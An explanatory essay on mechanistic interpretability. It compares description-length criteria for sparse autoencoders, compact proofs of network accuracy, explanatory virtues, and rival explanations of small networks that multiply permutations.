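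Ayonrinde and colleagues analyse the wasteful kind with a toy model. Suppose that some texts are in French and some are about law. An SAE could have one feature for each property, or three features that never occur together: "French only", "law only" and "both". Either set can reconstruct the activations exactly. Under independent additivity, the cost of the set is the sum of the costs of its features, and a feature that is on with probability p costs

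H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. If each property occurs in 10% of texts, the results are:

| Texts with both properties | Bits, two features | Bits, three features | Average active, two features | Average active, three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 8% | 0.938 | 0.685 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Sparsity favours three features in both cases, because the combined feature replaces two. Description length favours three only if the properties occur together in more than about 2.5% of texts, compared with the 1% expected if they were unrelated. Both sets convey the same information, so any difference in bits comes from redundancy between the features. In effect, description length favours the set whose features are closest to statistically independent.

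This is a reasonable way to avoid pointless splitting, but the result depends on the texts as well as the network. If most of the French texts were contracts, the criterion would favour a "French and legal" feature even if the network computed language and subject separately.

Arranging features in a hierarchy can save more bits. Suppose 20% of inputs involve animals and half of those involve birds. A conventional SAE might learn the features "bird" and "other animal", which would take 0.938 bits to send. Sending whether the input involves an animal, and then whether it involves a bird only if it does, takes 0.922 bits. Optimising for sparsity would never lead to this scheme, because a bird activates two features instead of one. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore suggest building SAEs whose features form trees, where a child feature can be active only if its parent is. People could still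 understand each tree separately.

### The test on handwritten digits

To try the method on real data, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, rather than on a network's activations. The SAEs varied in dictionary size and sparsity, but all had roughly the same mean squared error on test images, with a target of 0.0150. Rounding each strength to about 5 bits changed the error by about 0.0001.

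SAEs with small dictionaries and many active features learned dots and small fragments of digits, and used most of their bits to record feature strengths. SAEs with large dictionaries and few active features learned nearly whole digits from the dataset, and used many bits to record which features were active. The shortest descriptions came from SAEs in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Strokes are sensible parts of a digit, and the method found them without human ratings of the features. However, the judgement that strokes are more interpretable is based on looking at the pictures.

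Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite another 2024 work by Ayonrinde to say that replacing sparsity with description length "solved three key problems" for SAEs by avoiding undesired feature splitting, giving a principled choice of dictionary size and making the explanation unique. The paper that introduced the method supports a much weaker claim. Its evidence on splitting is the toy model with two properties, and its evidence on dictionary size is the digit experiment, at one error tolerance that the researchers chose. In the comments on the forum version, one author expected that an SAE that is best at one tolerance might not be best at another, though they had not tested this rigorously. The paper does not show that the shortest description is unique, and two different dictionaries could tie for shortest.

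### Different dictionaries for the same network

Research on language models gives reason to doubt uniqueness in particular. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. TopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest few features, varied more between runs than an older kind, even at the same sparsity. The digit experiment used a variant of TopK.

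Dictionary size matters too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder of a first. They found that features from a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, and that SAEs can miss features altogether. They recommend either looking for another way to find basic units or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Pearce and Sharkey, who wrote the MDL paper with Ayonrinde, also co-wrote this one.

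These results don't refute the MDL method, since they mostly show what happens when researchers train SAEs for sparsity. Later work also makes the instability look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Description length is unlikely to settle which of these rare features are right, because each adds so little to it. If a feature fires once in 10,000 tokens, encoding whether it is active takes only about 0.0015 bits per token.

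Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features fall within the same subspaces from run to run, even though the individual directions change. It may therefore be better to treat a group of directions as one unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) measures the description length of such codes on DINOv3, a vision model. At a fixed error, codes that switch small blocks of directions on and off together needed fewer bits than an ordinary SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four directions did best. This is much better evidence that MDL can compare explanations of a real network than the digits were. It supports the 2024 paper's suggestion that an SAE should match the structure of the data, but a shorter code for a network's activations isn't necessarily clearer to people.

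*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers more hope of finding basic units. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, larger dictionaries approximately recover more of the true "atoms", starting with the most common. A very small vocabulary might include a word like "sidewalktree" to save space, but a larger one would not need it. The theory also predicts that a broad feature that splits as the dictionary grows will reappear if the dictionary grows further. If so, some of the disagreement between SAEs of different sizes would come from dictionaries that are still too small.

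### Counting the cost to the reader

Gauderis and colleagues extend the approach from activations to whole networks. Their *compositional description length* is the sum of three costs:

- the wiring, or how the components connect;
- the components, or what each one computes;
- the interpretation, or what it takes to put the components into terms a person understands.

They group the first two as *representation complexity*, which depends only on the network and how one divides it up, so a computer can try to reduce it. Splitting a complicated component into simpler ones lowers the complexity of the components but adds connections between them. The total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest statement of the resulting explanation.

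Counting the bits needed for interpretation as well as representation solves the problem of the zip file, which is short but hard to put into human terms. If a new way of dividing up a network saves 4,000 bits of representation but adds 5,000 bits of interpretation, it makes the explanation worse. Gauderis and colleagues call this rule the parsimony criterion. They acknowledge that the number of bits needed for interpretation is subjective and depends on the person's goals, existing concepts and ability to compute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi had likewise said that the ideal explanation is relative to the interpreter. A chemist and a lawyer may need explanations of different lengths for the same component.

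To avoid measuring directly how hard a network is to interpret, Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure people find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that if the code ranks networks by how easy they are to interpret, compression always improves the explanation. But this condition assumes most of what one would want to prove, because someone still has to find out what people find easy and check that the code ranks networks the same way.

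Gauderis and colleagues also note that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, which people do not have. A few lines of code can generate a billion digits of pi, but no one could run that code by hand. Similarly, a short explanation of a network may take too long to work through to be useful.

### Explanatory Optimism

All of this assumes that networks have explanations short and familiar enough for people to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture *Explanatory Optimism*. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important in the behaviour of an intelligence that contains implicit explanations, provided the intelligence belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". The weak form is that they can understand most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave defining the complexity class and measuring "most" to future work, so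 neither form is yet precise enough to prove or refute.

The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on *alien concepts*, meaning concepts that matter to the computation but that people could not grasp even with help. A good explanation may be enough to teach an unfamiliar concept, so unfamiliar concepts are not necessarily alien. Large networks may converge on the same concepts, perhaps including ours, in which case the gap between their concepts and ours would shrink as networks grow. Or their concepts may stay different, but people can learn them.

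Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare minds to computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps any mind of a certain kind can understand any other, given notes and good explanations. But a person with enough paper could simulate a network by doing its arithmetic by hand and still not understand why it gave its answer, so the comparison doesn't show that a short explanation exists.

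Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore suggest a limit on length. An explanation that people can understand should be in natural language or some other readable form. Its length should grow more slowly than the number of parameters in the network and should not grow with the number of inputs. If length grew as the square root of the parameter count, a network a thousand times larger would need an explanation only about 32 times as long.

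Even this may be too long. In inneratom-ai's tests of the Gemma 3 models, the list of neurons needed for each token grew more slowly than the models but still became unmanageable. For Explanatory Optimism to hold, the explanation must also be small enough for a person to understand, which might mean grouping many neurons under a single idea.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no argument for the conjecture. Gauderis and colleagues do not assume it in their proofs. They suggest that if nobody can compress a network using a code designed for human readers, this would indicate that the network has no simpler interpretation. Such a failure would be evidence but not proof, because no general algorithm can find the shortest description of an arbitrary object, and the researchers may have missed a shorter description.

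## How do they choose between two rival explanations?

Part I.ii opens with a dispute about small networks that had learned to multiply permutations. A permutation is a reordering of a row of items, and multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Five items have 120 permutations, which together form the group S₅, so a network trained on S₅ can receive 14,400 different pairs. In 2023 two teams studied the same kind of network, with one hidden layer, and gave explanations that Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard as inconsistent with each other.

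Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that the network multiplies matrices. One can assign a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. In their account, the network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two in its hidden layer, and compares the result with the matrix of every possible answer.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) argued that the network works by elimination. Some of its neurons test whether the combined permutation moves item 1 to position 5. This happens only if the position where one permutation puts item 1 is the position from which the other fills position 5. In their example, the five possible positions have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the neuron subtracts one position's value from the other's. If the result is zero, the positions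 match, and any other result rules out every answer with item 1 in position 5. A neuron outputs zero for negative totals, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. The permutations that put a given item in a given position form a set called a coset, and 25 coset tests are enough to identify any permutation of five items.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. On their account, the network uses a small set of vectors that each permutation rearranges, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. It has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of vectors, so five vectors need at least 25 neurons. The score it gives a candidate answer then depends only on how that answer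 differs from the correct one.

This also explained a pattern that Chughtai's team had reported. S₅ has two representations by four-by-four matrices that cannot be broken down further, and networks learn one much more often than the other. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for the common one and ten for the rare one, and a set of ten would require 100 neurons.

### Testing an explanation with a proof

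Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by using it to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the correct answer's score is above the highest-scoring wrong answer's. It then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the correct answer leads by 5 and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must be right too. If they could reduce it by 6, the proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer for that input, even if the network gives one.

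Running the network on every pair would also prove its accuracy, so the explanation is useful here only if it shortens the proof. It does, because one run of the symmetrical idealised network covers all 14,400 pairs.

On 100 networks trained on S₅, checking every pair took 2.20 seconds on average, and the new program took 0.75. The new program guaranteed close to 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest, with a mean of 50.4%. The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the explanation, in some cases because pairs of vectors were missing. The mean guaranteed accuracy for the other 55 was 91.7%. A program based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. The matrix account does not specify how the hidden layer multiplies the matrices, and the researchers describe no separate program for it.

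The 0% result does not refute the coset account, because the researchers had to assume the worst about everything the account left open, and they acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The earlier experiments had not confirmed the account either. Stander and colleagues had tested it by intervening on the networks, but when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network to which the account could not apply, the results pointed in the same direction.

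### Virtues from four sources

Ayonrinde and Jaburi want general criteria for choosing between explanations. From four accounts of explanation, they collect *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They distinguish these from properties that researchers happen to value.

The Bayesian account, from Zachary Wojtowicz and Simon DeDeo, starts with accuracy, the probability that an explanation E gives to the observed data x:

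Acc(E) = P(x | E).

The logarithm of accuracy has two parts. Descriptiveness measures how well E predicts each observation separately, and co-explanation measures how much E gains by connecting them:

Desc(E) = Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | E)

CoEx(E) = log Acc(E) − Desc(E).

Suppose two lamps are each lit half the time, and someone sees both lit. If one switch controls both lamps, the probability that both are lit is 1/2. Multiplying the lamps' separate probabilities gives 1/4, so the co-explanation is log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. If the lamps are independent, the joint probability is also 1/4, so the co-explanation is 0.

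More co-explanation is not always better. Under the hypothesis that both lamps are always lit, seeing them lit is certain, so the hypothesis has perfect accuracy but no co-explanation. Descriptiveness and co-explanation add up to the logarithm of accuracy, so giving separate credit for all three counts the same success twice. Wojtowicz and DeDeo observe that conspiracy theories are often unusually co-explanatory because they connect many odd facts through hidden causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that such theories usually fail on simplicity.

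The other Bayesian virtues do not depend on the observed data. Precision, power and unification are the expected values, over possible data, of log accuracy, descriptiveness and co-explanation respectively. A precise explanation makes narrow, risky predictions, so "dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall". The last virtue is the explanation's prior probability given background theory.

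Ayonrinde and Jaburi take five virtues from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, scope (which they equate with unification), simplicity and fruitfulness. An explanation is fruitful if it predicts data that were not available when someone devised it, as general relativity predicted the bending of starlight that astronomers measured in 1919. They take the *nomological* virtue, which an explanation has if it appeals to general laws, from the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim.

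The physicist David Deutsch adds to falsifiability the requirement that an explanation be hard to vary. The Greek myth that winter comes when Demeter misses her daughter is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. But one could replace Demeter with another goddess and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score

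hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity.

In bits, this score is the negative of the total that the minimum description length principle minimises, where k(E) is the length of the explanation and −log Acc(E) is the length of the data encoded using it. The score penalises the myth for its goddesses, which add length without improving the fit. Deleting them leaves "it gets cold once a year", which scores higher but explains even less.

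The score also depends on the language used to measure complexity. Suppose explanation A takes 20 bits to state and leaves 100 bits of data to encode, while B takes 35 and leaves 90. A wins because its total is lower, 120 bits to 125. In a language with a short word for B's main concept, B might take only 25 bits to state, and it would win with 115. With Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, changing the programming language changes the result by at most a constant. But that constant may exceed the difference between two short explanations.

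### How the methods compare

Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four methods by how much each rewards these virtues. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and represents each group by a typical member. Researchers can test its predictions and simplify it by using fewer groups, but it gives no causal mechanism and may do badly on new data if outliers distort the groups.

SAEs do better on accuracy and on data outside the training set. They also get some credit for co-explanation, because the same dictionary has to account for all of a layer's activations. But they may be easy to vary. Some features help to reconstruct activations but barely affect the network's output, so a researcher could change them with little consequence. Researchers can also enlarge the dictionary or allow more active features without a clear reason. Description length, on which Ayonrinde based an earlier criterion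 for SAEs, gives some guidance on dictionary size but does not show which features matter causally.

Circuits do well on causal mechanism, falsifiability and accuracy. But researchers usually study one circuit at a time, so circuits get little credit for unification or co-explanation. Researchers also have few general laws for predicting which circuits a network will contain.

Compact proofs come out best. The method rewards accuracy through the bound and simplicity through the length of the proof. Precise explanations give tighter bounds, and a bound above zero generally requires a causal mechanism. However, the comparison with other methods is not entirely fair, because compact proofs evaluate explanations that researchers have found by other means, so a proof based on a circuit does not compete with the circuit itself.

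The ratings are also Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own judgements. Their rubric has three levels for most virtues, described in terms such as "moderate emphasis", and they do not report asking anyone else to apply it. Both had helped develop methods on the list, Ayonrinde with SAEs and Jaburi with compact proofs.

### Tight bounds and short proofs

The idea of compact proofs comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by paying more attention to larger numbers, with attention rising by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copying what they attend to. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that relied on this explanation to different degrees.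 Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Approximate operations | Mean guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the details of how attention works | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second strategy relies on a theorem that if one of these networks is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on the more varied inputs related to them. The third strategy saves more work by replacing many separate cases with a single worst case, but this loosens the bound.

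Better understanding of the network can recover some of the loss. The third strategy uses the fact that some quantities inside the network hardly vary. Without using that fact, the guaranteed accuracy falls from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. The bounds also tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, even when the proofs were the same length. This supports Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that the method measures something about explanations as well as networks. But proving the network's accuracy doesn't prove that the explanation used to find the proof is true, and a different explanation might give an equally good bound.

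The main obstacle to scaling is noise, the small errors that remain because an explanation never fits exactly. If nobody knows how the errors in different components combine, a proof has to allow for the worst combination. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of what typically happens.

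Wu and colleagues extended the method to networks with a layer of non-linear neurons, which the transformers lacked, but these networks were still tiny. In May 2025 Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that nobody knew how to get informative bounds for much larger models. They cited a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Gross and others on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations. Fine-tuning could reduce the noise, but the proof would then be about the altered network.

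### Weighing the virtues

Even with perfect ratings, someone would have to decide how much each virtue counts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat causal mechanism and falsifiability as essential, and consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important for choosing between explanations, but they give no weights. Counting virtues would not work, because by their own assessment the full trace of a network's arithmetic satisfies seven of the rubric's 14 criteria and is still a bad explanation.

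Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, where improving one virtue means giving up some of another. This rules out any explanation that is worse than another in every respect, but it doesn't settle the choice between a proof that guarantees 95.3% in 34 million operations and one that guarantees 70.2% in 2 million. Gauderis and colleagues adopt a faithfulness threshold, which avoids the need to weight the virtues, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

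Simplicity is a particular problem because Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer three measures of it: the number of entities in an explanation (parsimony), its description length (conciseness), and its Kolmogorov complexity. These can conflict, as sparsity and description length did over when to split SAE features. Compact proofs effectively add a fourth measure, the computing time needed to check the proof, though a proof that is quick to check may be unreadable to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the right measure of simplicity is an open question, and make finding it one of their three priorities for the field.

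Another priority is to find general laws, even though a law alone does not count as a valid mechanistic explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that this contrast between laws and mechanisms is a false dichotomy, because a mechanistic explanation can also cite laws, which can help to unify what happens at a lower level. For the permutation networks, for example, Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that networks which separate right from wrong answers by the widest possible margin do so equally for all inputs. They suggest that this may help explain why many networks learn the symmetrical circuit, and they describe how the circuit works separately. The reply does not cover explanations that need no mechanism, such as a proof that a network could not have distinguished two inputs.

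### Choosing for a purpose

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers with different goals may reasonably weigh the virtues differently. In Part I.i, they connect this to "Dmitry's Koan", a maxim that one can interpret a neural network only at a given scale of precision. For the transformers that find the largest number, for example, "the network copies the number it attends to" is a good explanation of average performance. At a finer scale it is wrong, because the copying is unreliable for numbers below about seven. This affects only around 0.01% of inputs, since all four numbers have to be that small. The exception matters to someone who will use the network only on small numbers, but not to someone who wants to know its average accuracy.

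The choice also depends on a background theory, B, which appears in the formulas for both an explanation's prior probability and its description length. To a mathematician who knows how groups act on vectors, the account of the permutation networks is short and natural. Someone without this knowledge would need a much longer version and might not have thought to look for the vectors.

Two researchers who agree on the purpose, precision and background theory can judge by the same standard which explanation is better. But if they start from different theories, they cannot use the virtues alone to decide which theory to adopt.

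### When two explanations tie

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the virtues may not single out one explanation even when everyone agrees on how to apply them. It treats the virtues as priors, or as limits on which explanations to consider. These are legitimate ways to narrow the choice, but they cannot always replace missing evidence.

In the paper's example, a network takes an input of 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B both reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly, and both are as small as possible. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any preference that treats the two nodes alike gives no reason to pick one circuit over the other.

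An intervention can show that both circuits are incomplete. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, so only the circuit with both nodes passes both tests.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that one criterion they discuss, completeness, gives the same answer. A circuit is *complete* if removing any of its parts has the same effect on the circuit as on the whole network. The circuit that contains only A fails this test, because removing A leaves nothing in the circuit, while the network still works through B. But checking completeness requires intervening on the network, so the choice here is based on evidence rather than a preference for simplicity. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal all the redundant pathways.

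The paper instead proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model for answering a chosen set of questions about the network. Researchers would state which questions matter, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. Once these are fixed, finding the best explanation is an objective problem. If several explanations tie, researchers should report all of them and say how uncertain they are. The paper also recommends comparisons with randomised networks, and a test on BERT, an early language model, shows why. The researchers trained classifiers to read the sentiment of film reviews from each of BERT's layers. The classifiers beat random guessing on every layer, but on no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in 100 randomised copies.

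Researchers can take this approach and still believe that the network contains a true algorithm, but the paper argues that anyone who hopes to find one needs evidence that singles it out. The approach also requires judgement, since a researcher could choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that researchers disclose their choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to come up with hypotheses rather than test them.
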